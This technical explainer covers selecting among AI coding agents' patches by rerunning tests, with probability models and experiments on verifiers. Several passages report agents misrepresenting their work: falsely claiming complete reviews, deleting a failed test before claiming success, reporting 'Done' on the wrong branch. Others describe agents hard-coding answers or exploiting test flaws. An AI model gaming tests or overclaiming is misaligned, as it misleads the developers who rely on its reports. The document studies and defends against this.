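# Choosing between AI-written code patches by rerunning tests: what a clean rerun shows and what it does not

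## Rerunning tests to choose between patches

AI coding agents are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands, and that work through programming tasks largely on their own. Separate attempts at the same task seldom produce the same patch, so developers often run several and then need a way to choose one. One way is to rerun tests using a separate program, the verifier. It applies each patch to an untouched copy of the code, runs the project's tests there and keeps the patch that does best. Developers then don't have to rely on an agent's report of its own tests. The main difficulty is that the project's tests may not distinguish good patches from bad ones.

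A patch is a text file that lists the lines to remove from a codebase and the lines to replace them with. When there are several patches for the same task, each is a candidate patch. A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the output with the expected output. A project's tests make up its test suite.

Suppose a function (a named piece of code) should take a list of numbers and return only the positive ones, but it is broken and returns every list unchanged. The project has three tests for it. Given −3, 4, 0, 7, the function should return 4, 7. Given −1, −2, it should return an empty list, and given an empty list, it should also return an empty list. The broken function fails the first two tests. These are fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the correct change and pass after it. The function already passes the third test and should still pass it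 after the change. That makes the third a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken behaviour that worked.

Much of the research on real codebases uses tasks designed like those in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 2,294 past bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each task includes the code as it stood before the fix, the developers' own fix (the reference patch) and the tests they added with it. The agent receives the report and the old code but not the added tests. These are hidden tests as long as the agent cannot find them elsewhere, and *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) describes cleaning the project's version history for that reason. Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 further tests of existing behaviour. The codebases average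 438,000 lines, so a candidate patch can break existing behaviour in many places.

Suppose three agents each return a patch for the list function. The first keeps every number above zero and is correct. The second keeps the same numbers but converts each to a whole number before returning it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) includes this code in an appendix as the answer a model called CodeGen-6B gave to an exercise from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The third patch, invented here for contrast, contains no rule about positive numbers. It returns 4, 7 for the list −3, 4, 0, 7 and an empty list for anything else.

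| Input | In the test suite? | Correct patch | Patch that converts to whole numbers | Patch with hard-coded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 4, 0, 7 | yes | 4, 7 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |
| −1, −2 | yes | empty | empty | empty |
| empty list | yes | empty | empty | empty |
| 5, 2 | no | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | empty (wrong) |
| 0.5, −1.2, 3.7 | no | 0.5, 3.7 | 0, 3 (wrong) | empty (wrong) |

All three patches pass the whole suite, and they will pass it on every rerun. Researchers call such patches plausible. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausibility, which means passing a specified test suite, from correctness, which concerns everything the program is supposed to do. A verifier makes a false acceptance if it accepts either of the wrong patches, and a false rejection if it rejects a correct one. The fault in CodeGen's answer was found only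 because an extended version of the HumanEval tests includes decimals. The same line of code would have been correct if the exercise had concerned only whole numbers.

### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Agents usually run tests while they work and finish with a message about how the work went. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such messages are. Its evaluation, OverclaimBench, gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with a record of the files the agent had opened. The scoring was lenient, since seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs the final report was misleading, most often because the agent claimed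 a complete review and otherwise because it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

OverclaimBench covers file review, so its figures do not measure how often agents misreport test runs. Smyth and colleagues also made the jobs long and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler material did not reliably produce overclaiming. The problem looks milder in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

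Even a low rate of false reports matters if a selector relies on agents' reports to choose between patches. It would rank a patch falsely reported to pass every test above one accurately reported to fail a test, so it would tend to favour agents that misreport.

### From several candidates to one

The verifier works from the patch and ignores the message. In *SWE-Master* (2026), for instance, the evaluators record an agent's edits as differences from the original code and apply those differences to the original repository, so that whatever else the agent left lying around in its workspace drops out. For a SWE-bench task, Jimenez and colleagues set out the rerun in roughly these steps:

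1. Discard all changes and reset the code to the task's starting point.
2. Activate the software environment for that release of the project and install the project in it.
3. Add the official tests.
4. Apply the candidate patch. If it does not apply, try to repair its formatting once; if it still does not apply, score it zero.
5. Run the tests and save the log.
6. Turn the log into a list of tests with a pass or fail for each, and compare it with the tests that ought to pass. A test missing from the log counts as failed.

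This procedure adds the official tests before applying the candidate patch, so a patch that edits test files could in principle alter them. *Pdb or Not to Be* restores the test files to their official state before grading, which undoes any such edit.

Once every candidate has been tested, the verifier has a grid of results, with a row for each patch and a column for each test. It can use the grid for verification or for ranking. Stroebl and colleagues define verification as accepting or rejecting each candidate independently, and ranking as picking the best of several. Benchmark scoring is a strict form of verification. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) reports that under the SWE-bench rules, a patch is rejected if it fails even one test, and a partial fix counts the same as no fix.

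A working repair system must choose a single patch, and it tends to combine test results with other evidence. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes Passerine, which repairs internal bugs at Google. Passerine starts several attempts in parallel and rejects every patch that does not build or that fails a test depending on the changed files. Simple warning signs also count against a patch, such as a failure in the last test run of the agent's session. A language model then writes a description of what a fix should do and rejects patches that fall short. Passerine groups the remaining patches by their text, after standardizing variable names and spacing, and takes one from the largest group. If groups tie, it chooses the patch with fewer lines. At most one patch per bug goes to a human reviewer, who must approve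 it before it enters the codebase.

Without the language model's review, the procedure puts each of the three patches for the list function in its own group, because they differ in substance. The line count probably removes the hard-coded version, which needs an extra line or two. The correct patch and the converting patch are each one line long, and nothing else in the procedure separates them. If a fourth agent had made the same conversion error, the vote would have selected the converting patch.

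Passerine's test filter also depends on which tests exist. SWE-bench can supply official fail-to-pass tests because human developers had already fixed the bug and written them. A new bug report does not come with these tests. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, points out that work on real issues cannot assume a test that triggers the bug. The verifier then has the project's regression tests and whatever tests the agents write.

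*PhoenixRepair* (2026) uses both existing tests and tests written by agents. It collects tests that already pass, removes those unsuitable as regression tests, and runs every candidate on the rest. It then ranks the candidates by a weighted combination of their pass rate and the quality of each agent's tests, as assessed by another agent. In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), eight runs each produce a patch and a set of tests, and the selector scores the patches by applying the tests across runs. For the list function, a single run that tested 3.7 could expose the conversion error, but the extra tests would not help if all eight runs tested only whole numbers.

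Tests that helped choose a patch cannot serve as independent evidence that the choice was good. Wu and colleagues center their audit of 33 studies on this distinction, separating the checks that were visible while a system searched for a patch from the evidence that evaluators held back for the final assessment.

### Five claims in "the tests pass"

Someone who reports that the tests pass is usually asking the listener to accept five things:

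1. The tests ran.
2. They ran on this patch.
3. They ran in a known environment.
4. The patch did not influence the measurement.
5. The tests would have caught the errors that matter.

In a clean rerun, the verifier applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code in a known environment and runs the tests again. This is a good way to check claims about what ran and where. A claim that tests ran can be false even if nobody lied. Test software can skip tests, or the program that reads the log can misread it, and the summary may still look like success. Wu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to keep the name and outcome of each test along with the logs. The SWE-bench rule about missing tests guards against the same problem.

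Tests can also run on code that differs from what the agent delivers. An agent may edit the code after its last test run, for example, or upload its work to the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) documents a case in which an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work and reported "Done". It had uploaded to a different branch (a parallel line of the code) from the one used by the change request it was supposed to update. The test results were genuine, but the request still lacked the work. A verifier that fetched and tested the delivered patch would at least have examined the right code.

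A pass can depend on something the agent installed or changed in its environment. Rerunning the tests in a fresh environment built from a fixed recipe keeps such leftovers from affecting the result. Even then, some tests give different outcomes on identical code, so *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) ran each candidate task three times and kept only those whose outcomes stayed the same.

A clean rerun only partly prevents a patch from influencing its own test results. Restoring the official test files undoes edits to them, but the tests still have to run the patched code, and that code can affect the verdict. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of older repair systems in which Qi and colleagues reran archived patches. Some of the patches were for the PHP interpreter, the program that executes PHP code, and the test setup used the patched interpreter in judging its own tests. A fresh machine with the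 same setup would have reproduced the flaw. Agents can also exploit such flaws on purpose.

A clean rerun doesn't support the claim that the tests would have caught the errors that matter. The converting patch returns 4, 7 for −3, 4, 0, 7 in every environment, and repeating the test doesn't add a decimal to its input. The same problem occurs in larger programs. In another case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent had to make sure that certain database tables had their indexes, the structures that speed up lookups. Two relevant tests passed, and a rerun would have confirmed both passes. The agent reported that all tasks were complete, but for tables whose keys already combined several columns, the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes.

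Research datasets sometimes label patches "correct" when they have only passed the tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applied candidate patches to 619 tasks, reran the official tests and put the patches that passed into a "correct" pool. After selection, that pool holds 27,749 of the benchmark's 82,579 patches. By that rule, all three patches for the list function would count as correct. The label is workable shorthand if readers remember that "correct" here means plausible.

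A rerun replaces the agent's claim about a result with a record that other people can reproduce. The record doesn't show how competent the agent is or what it intended. CodeGen's conversion looks like an ordinary mistake, and the hard-coded answers would look like cheating to most reviewers, but both pass the same three tests as the correct patch. Hidden tests would help against hard-coding, because an agent has to know the tested answers to copy them in. A hidden test on 5, 2 would expose the hard-coded patch. Hidden tests would help less against the conversion, because CodeGen didn't need to know the tests to pass them. Its patch passed because the people who wrote the tests had tried only whole numbers.

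## Theory: how tests that miss errors limit selection

The harm from a gap in the tests depends on how often agents write wrong patches that pass because of it. For a single task, three probabilities determine the harm. The success rate, r, is the chance that one attempt produces a correct patch. Completeness, c, is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct patch, and soundness, s, is the chance that it rejects a wrong one.

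Take a hard task with r = 0.13, c = 1 and s = 0.75, and suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at it. About 130 patches are correct, and the tests accept them all. The other 870 are wrong. The tests reject three quarters of these and accept about 218. So about 348 patches pass, and only 37% of them are correct. In general, the chance that an accepted patch is correct is:

cr / (cr + (1 − s)(1 − r))

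Statisticians call this quantity precision. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for any question whose answers are either right or wrong.

Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by c / (1 − s), which is 4 in this example. On an easy task, where 87% of attempts succeed, this raises precision to 96%. On the hard task, the odds rise from about 1:7 to 4:7, so an accepted patch is still more likely to be wrong than right.

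### What more attempts can and cannot do

The formula for precision does not include the number of attempts. Running ten thousand attempts instead of one thousand would yield ten times as many passing patches, both correct and wrong, so precision would stay at 37%. Rerunning the same tests also leaves precision unchanged, as long as their results are stable.

More attempts do raise the chance that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combines the two effects for a selector that picks at random among the patches that pass. If a is the chance that any one patch passes (0.3475 for the hard task), the chance of submitting a correct patch after N attempts is:

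precision × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

For the hard task, this gives the following results:

| Attempts | Some candidate is correct | Selector submits a correct patch | Selector submits a wrong patch | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 22% | 65% |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 10 | 75% | 37% | 62% | 1% |
| 50 | over 99% | 37% | 63% | under 1% |

After fifty attempts, the pool almost certainly contains a correct patch, but the selector still submits a wrong one 63% of the time. The oracle rate is the share of tasks with at least one correct patch in the pool, which is the highest success rate any selector could achieve.

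Studies of repeated attempts often report an oracle rate, which counts an issue as solved if any of the attempted patches passes the official tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The 56% is an oracle rate, and a developer with a new bug would not have the official tests to pick out a passing patch.

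The ceiling matters little when there are few candidates and the tests rarely accept a wrong patch. Iyengar proves that false acceptances can lower the chance of success by at most N times the chance that the tests accept a wrong patch, where N is the number of candidates. With five candidates and a 1% chance of false acceptance, the loss is at most five percentage points.

### False rejections and unstable tests

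Stroebl and colleagues argue that rejecting a correct patch is less serious than accepting a wrong one, because the agent can try again. This holds fully only if the tests never accept a wrong patch. On the hard task, lowering completeness from 1 to 0.5 reduces precision from 37% to 23%, because half of the correct patches now fail while all the wrong ones that passed before still pass.

If there is only one attempt, a false rejection leaves nothing to submit. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks, the verifier was a language model that scored patches without running code. When it discarded every patch scoring below 0.5, the share of issues resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

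False rejections can be common even in established benchmarks. Brown and colleagues checked CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, by running its tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Of 122 problems, 35 had listed solutions that failed. Some problems allowed several valid outputs but had tests that accepted only one. Others had automatically generated inputs that broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specified a positive integer. An agent's correct program could pass these tests only if it also happened to match these quirks.

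*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a similar audit of a benchmark for reviving old software with coding agents. The audit found 28 defects in the verifiers, of which 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. The imbalance may partly arise because a bad solution that passes is less likely to prompt an investigation than a good one that fails.

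Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same patch. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference patches put the items in order and passed reliably, but some of the model's patches didn't and passed only when the items happened to come out in the right order.

Generating more patches makes it more likely that a wrong one passes by luck. If each wrong patch passes 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 88%. Requiring three passes in a row cuts each wrong patch's chance from 10% to 0.1%, if the runs are independent. It also rejects more correct patches, since a correct patch that passes 90% of the time would pass all three runs only 73% of the time.

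### Why later passes deserve less trust

When a developer uses the same tests on many tasks and lets the agent keep trying until a patch passes, a patch that passes on the third attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model that has two kinds of task. Easy tasks make up 58% and have a success rate of 0.87, while hard tasks make up 42% and have a success rate of 0.13. Completeness is 1 and soundness is 0.75 for both. These values describe Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, on the HumanEval exercises.

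On the first attempt, the chance of a correct patch is 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13, or 55.9%. The tests accept every correct patch, but they also accept wrong patches on 11.0% of tasks. Precision is therefore 55.9 / 66.9, or about 84%.

Only a rejection leads to a second attempt. The tests reject 9.75% of patches for easy tasks (0.13 × 0.75) and 65.25% of patches for hard ones (0.87 × 0.75). The chance that a task reaches attempt k is therefore:

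0.58 × 0.0975^(k−1) + 0.42 × 0.6525^(k−1)

For the second attempt, this comes to 0.057 + 0.274, or 33.1%. Hard tasks now make up 83% of what remains, so the mix of tasks has changed even though no task has become harder.

| Attempt | Tasks that reach it | Hard tasks among those | Tests accept a correct patch | Tests accept a wrong patch | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 83.5% |
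| 2 | 33.1% | 83% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 97% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 41.8% |

The two columns on acceptance give percentages of all tasks. With further attempts, precision falls towards 37.4%, the figure for hard tasks alone.

Further attempts still raise the share of tasks that end with a correct patch, from 55.9% after one attempt to 71.6% with unlimited attempts. But they also raise the share that end with a wrong accepted patch, from 11.0% to 28.4%. Whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong patch does.

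Even if computing is free, another attempt is worthwhile only while its precision is above a threshold that depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%, and the developer should stop after two attempts. If a wrong patch does twice as much harm, the threshold is 67%, and only the first attempt is worthwhile. At ten times the harm, the threshold is 91%, and the developer should not use this model at all.

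Stroebl and colleagues reach the same conclusions, although their formula for the value of an attempt appears to contain an error. It calculates the chance of reaching attempt k from the updated shares of easy and hard tasks rather than the original 58% and 42%. That would put the chance of reaching the second attempt at 56% instead of 33%. The error changes the size of each attempt's expected value but not its sign, so the best number of attempts stays the same.

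### When a weaker model cannot catch up

A weak model cannot match a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if its precision after testing is lower than the strong model's success rate on one attempt. This limits one attraction of repeated attempts, which is that a cheap, weak model might match an expensive, strong one by trying more often.

On the hard task, the weak model's precision is 37%. A strong model that succeeds 60% of the time does better with a single untested attempt. To match it, the weak model would need tests that reject 90% of its wrong patches instead of 75%. This comparison favors the weak model, because the strong model could use the tests too.

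Stroebl and colleagues looked for this effect in HumanEval and in MBPP, a similar set of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier, then used much larger test sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check whether the programs that passed were correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. The models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4o was the strongest.

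When a weaker model's program passed the original tests, it was more likely to fail the larger set than a stronger model's. Even with unlimited attempts, several models would have remained below GPT-4o's score for a single attempt. Much of the gap came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct. The inequality applies to models of any age, but the size of the gap may differ for current agents working on large codebases.

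The researchers then penalized false acceptances. They shuffled each model's 200 attempts at each HumanEval task 1,000 times and recorded the result of stopping at the first attempt that passed. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong one lost between zero and eight. With a penalty of four, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. For some models and penalties it was zero. The best limit varied much more at lower penalties. False acceptances rose steeply with further attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

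Wrong programs that passed the tests also broke instructions about naming, comments and line length more often than correct programs did. A selector might use these violations to choose between patches that pass the same tests, though the experiment did not try this.

### Soundness depends on who wrote the patch

The two-task model gives the tests a single value for soundness. Iyengar reanalysed the same HumanEval programs and found that soundness varied with the language model that wrote them. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 language models, the tests almost always accepted a larger share of the wrong programs from the stronger ones.

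Iyengar measures something different from Stroebl and colleagues, despite presenting this as a replication of their work. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rises. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. If GPT-4o succeeded 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, then at Iyengar's rates about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

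A likely reason for the pattern is that a weak model's mistakes tend to show up on almost any input, while a strong model's mistakes affect only unusual ones. Whatever the cause, developers need to measure soundness again when they change the model that writes the patches. If the verifier gives a score, they can also raise the pass mark. Iyengar tested 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) on mathematics problems. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of them accepted wrong answers more often from the stronger of two models. The pattern disappeared once Iyengar adjusted the pass mark so that the two models' correct answers passed equally often. A pass-or-fail test suite has no pass mark to adjust, so developers have to write better tests to make it stricter.

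Iyengar also measured how much errors cluster on the same problems. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem from a mathematics benchmark in 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Adding another model, Gemma-7B, helped less than expected because it struggled with many of the same problems. A forecast that assumed the two models failed independently predicted a gain of five percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. Coding agents also share failures. All 175 systems that Iyengar examined failed to solve the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

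Different verifiers can also make the same errors. When eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Using a majority vote of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so precision hardly changed. On a set of graduate-level science questions, voting helped by up to 4.8 percentage points. Extra votes lower precision only if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances.

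Extra tests can also miss the same errors, for example if they all give the list function whole numbers. The problem is worse if whatever misled the agent also misleads the test writer. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a false statement to task descriptions and found that models given the same statement wrote fewer tests that could contradict it.

No fixed rule handles all this, so Iyengar proposes running a small trial with known correct answers, estimating the error rates from it, and using them to choose the number of attempts. On new tasks, the best version of this method came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The calculation assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, and near-identical patches would violate that assumption.

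### Stopping at the first pass or ranking a pool

A developer can stop at the first patch that passes every test, or generate a fixed number of patches and rank them by how many tests they pass. If several patches in the pool pass every test and the selector picks one of them at random, its precision is the same as if it had stopped at the first pass, so stopping early only saves attempts. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping early succeeded about as often while spending 5–25% less.

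When no patch passes every test, a strict verifier returns nothing, while a ranking returns the patch with the fewest failures. If the tests never reject a correct patch, that patch must be wrong, so ranking only adds wrong submissions. If one of the tests is faulty or flaky, ranking may return a correct patch that failed it. In a large enough pool, some patch will usually pass every test, and ranking then has the same limit as the strict verifier.

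With finer scores, a larger pool can make the choice worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied selection by reward-model scores. Suppose correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. In a small pool, the higher average usually puts a correct answer on top. In a large pool, the top score is more likely to be an extreme one, and most extreme scores belong to wrong answers. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the balance tips at a pool size of roughly:

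exp(d² / 2v²)

Here d is the difference between the two averages and v is the difference between the two standard deviations. If d is 1 and v is 0.5, the crossover occurs at about seven candidates.

Counts of passed tests have a maximum, so they cannot reach extreme values in this way. A larger pool could still do harm if patches that pass every test are less likely to be correct than patches that fail one or two. This could happen if one test requires the wrong behaviour, since a correct patch would fail it and a patch with hard-coded answers would pass.

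Dorner and colleagues prove that, if a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, a larger pool of answers never lowers accuracy. Under the same condition, stopping at the first answer above a set score is at least as accurate as picking the top-ranked answer from a pool, for the same average number of attempts. Any advantage disappears as the number of attempts grows. Their experiments used mathematics questions, not code.

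They also show that a small trial can be misleading. On one question, different verifiers gave almost identical accuracy with up to three attempts and then diverged, so a curve fitted to the early results would have missed the divergence. Iyengar's method instead estimates the verifier's error rates. When the selector used a pass mark on SWE-bench Verified, the method's forecasting errors were smaller than those of curve fitting (2.7 percentage points against 6.7). When the selector took the highest-scoring patch, the method's errors were larger (3.3 against 1.6), because the result then depended on a few very high scores that a small trial rarely contains.

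### When the agent can aim at the tests

Any test suite accepts some wrong patches. The soundness of test-based selection depends on how often the agent writes one of these. An agent that cannot see the tests does so by accident, but one that can read the tests, or that keeps revising until the failures disappear, can do so much more often.

In the extreme case, every wrong patch contains hard-coded answers to the visible tests. Soundness is then zero and a pass carries no information. On the hard task, precision would fall from 37% to 13%, which is the agent's success rate without any selection. If the agent tailors only one in five of its wrong patches to the tests, the share of wrong patches that pass rises from 25% to 40%, and precision falls to 27%.

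Seeing the tests can also help an agent solve the task properly, since they show what the code should do. Suppose that access to the tests raises the success rate from 0.13 to 0.30 but lowers soundness from 0.75 to 0.25. The agent then writes more than twice as many correct patches, and the share of patches that pass rises from 35% to 83%, but precision falls slightly, from 37% to 36%. If a separate hidden suite then rejected three quarters of the remaining wrong patches and no correct ones, precision would rise to 70%.

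Feedback from tests also makes attempts depend on one another. A failure gives the agent information about what the tests require, so its next patch may be closer to a real solution or better fitted to the tests. The formula for reaching attempt k assumes that neither happens.

Training can have a similar effect even if the agent never sees the tests for its task. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect tests may learn to exploit the weaknesses of such tests. A developer therefore needs to measure soundness on patches from the agent that will do the work, given the same access to the tests as it will have in use.

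## Experiments that compare ways of selecting a patch

To compare selectors, researchers give each one the same pool of candidate patches and count how often it picks a correct one. Random choice provides the baseline, and the oracle rate is the highest possible score. If random choice solves 40% of tasks and the oracle rate is 60%, a selector that solves 50% closes half the gap. Researchers can use this share to roughly compare experiments whose agents differ in strength.

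All the experiments in this section use SWE-bench Verified and count a patch as "correct" if it passes the benchmark's official tests. Those tests have faults, so a selector can lose credit for rejecting a wrong patch that passes them. With one exception, the selectors had no access to the official tests. They relied on the project's existing tests, new tests written by models, or a model's judgement of the patch.

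### Voting with model-written tests

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces patches and tests together. The model Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes a short script meant to reproduce the reported bug. It then writes a patch, runs the script with and without the patch, and revises the script and the patch. Ten independent attempts at each issue yield ten patches and ten scripts. The selector runs every script on every patch, which takes 100 runs, and counts how many scripts each patch passes.

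A patch's result on its own script is weak evidence, because the model can keep adjusting the script until it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The other nine scripts are a better check because they come from separate attempts, although the same model wrote them all.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing:

- Take the patch that passes the most scripts.
- Show a model the issue, the relevant code and all ten patches, and let it choose.
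- Keep the three patches that pass the most scripts, preferring shorter patches in a tie, and let a model choose among them.
- Keep the same three, but let the model write new tests to tell them apart. After seeing each test's output on all three patches and on the original code, the model either writes another test or makes its choice.

All four did better than random choice. Having a model choose among all ten patches did worse than counting passes, but limiting its choice to the top three did better. The version that could write new tests did best, solving 57.4% of issues. Random choice solved 45.8% and the oracle rate was 69.8%, so this version closed 48% of the gap between them. The final selection step accounted for about 6% of the system's $2,292 cost. Writing the scripts, which also helped the model write its patches, accounted for another 19%.

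The selector closed less of the gap between random choice and the oracle when the patches came from different systems. Ehrlich and colleagues combined their own system's choices with the submissions of the four systems then at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. With five patches per issue, the oracle rate rose to 80.8%. Random choice scored 60.9% and the selector 66.2%, which closed 27% of the gap. The best of the five systems alone solved 62.8%, so the practical gain was 3.4 percentage points. The selector had less information in this experiment because the researchers skipped the vote by scripts for such a small pool. Each patch was also a system's final submission, so the systems had probably already rejected some of the patches that were easier to rule out.

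### Adding regression tests and a trained verifier

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) ran the projects' own regression tests, which CodeMonkeys did not, and measured how much they contribute to selecting a patch. The agent made 26 attempts at each task, with an oracle rate of 64.4%, and two kinds of verifier scored the attempts.

The test-based verifier first keeps only the patches that pass the most regression tests. Another model, which the researchers trained to write tests, then explores the project and writes a script of ten tests meant to reproduce the bug and cover unusual inputs. Each remaining patch scores one point for every new test it passes, and the patches already removed score zero.

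The other verifier is execution-free, meaning that it scores an attempt without running any code. It is a language model that Jain and colleagues trained on records of successful and unsuccessful attempts. It reads the task, the record of the agent's work and the final patch, and then answers YES or NO to whether the attempt succeeded. Its score is the probability it gives to YES, as a share of the two answers:

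P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Used alone, the test-based verifier solved 43.7% of tasks and the execution-free verifier 42.8%. Both had levelled off early, so further attempts added little. The researchers then built a hybrid, which keeps the patches with the highest execution-free scores, applies the regression filter to them, and ranks the rest by:

number of new tests passed + execution-free score

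The execution-free score lies between 0 and 1, so at this stage it only breaks ties. A patch that passes seven tests and has an execution-free score of 0.1 gets a total of 7.1. It beats a patch that passes six tests and has an execution-free score of 0.9, which gets 6.9.

The hybrid solved 51.0% of tasks, compared with 34.4% for a single attempt by the agent. If the single-attempt rate is the floor, the hybrid closed about 55% of the gap, the test-based verifier 31%, and the execution-free verifier 28%.

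More than half of the hybrid's advantage over the execution-free verifier came from existing regression tests, which raised the score from 42.9% to 47.4%. Adding the new tests then raised it to 51.0%. With tests from Agentless, a repair system that follows a fixed sequence of steps, in place of the trained test writer's, the score was 48.8%. Adding tests also helped more than adding patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches per task raised the score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test writer five more times instead raised it to 49.3% and was usually cheaper.

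### Why so few generated tests help

A test helps a selector only if it gives different results on correct and incorrect patches, as a test on 3.7 would for the list function. Jain and colleagues compared the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches for each problem. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the two. They examined tests from their own test writer, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from Agentless. Many of the tests passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed even on the reference patch, mostly because the tests contained errors.

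Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if an incorrect patch passes it and a correct patch fails it. Suppose a model misreads the list task as asking for whole numbers and writes a test that expects 0.5 and 3.7 to become 0 and 3. The converting patch would pass and the correct patch would fail. Toxic tests are rare, but on a small share of problems they make up as much as 10% of the generated tests. Even one can matter when so few tests distinguish the patches. If only two of twenty tests give different results on a correct and an incorrect patch, and one of those two is toxic, the patches tie.

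The hybrid limits this damage by considering only patches that the execution-free verifier rates highly, so fewer bad patches can benefit from a toxic test. Without that step, the hybrid's score fell from 51.0% to 49.8%.

Counting passes or votes also fails when several attempts make the same mistake. Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, call this a consensus error. If most of the ten scripts in a system like CodeMonkeys are based on the same misreading of the issue, the patches that share it will get most of the votes.

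Mao and colleagues also found that patches an agent had tested itself were almost as likely to be wrong as its patches overall. The model Kimi-K2-Instruct wrote tests, ran them and revised its patch in 440 of 500 attempts, and 157 of those patches (35.7%) were still wrong, compared with an overall failure rate of 36.8%.

EGSS tries to solve this by pooling the debugging steps from every attempt. An agent turns them into one test suite, together with the project's regression tests and new edge cases. Patches with a high enough pass rate on that suite go to several different models, and each model votes for one. With EGSS, Kimi-K2-Instruct's score rose from 63.2% to 72.2%, and GLM-4.6's rose from 65.8% to 74.6%. These gains do not isolate the effect of selection, because EGSS also changes the search for patches by having the agent explore more alternatives at steps where it is unsure which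 tool to use. The pooled suite could also repeat a consensus error, since it is built partly from the attempts that contain the error.

### Verifiers that read the agent's account

R2E-Gym's execution-free verifier reads a record that includes the agent's own comments on how the work is going. To see how much the record mattered, Jain and colleagues trained another version that was given only the final patch. It scored 37.6%, compared with 42.8% for the version given the record as well.

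They also looked at one incorrect patch for the mathematics library SymPy that the verifier had accepted. They measured attention, a rough indication of which parts of the input a model draws on most. The two passages with the most attention were both the agent's own assessments. In one, a summary, the agent claimed to have handled edge cases and kept the code compatible with older uses. In the other, it said that the fix worked.

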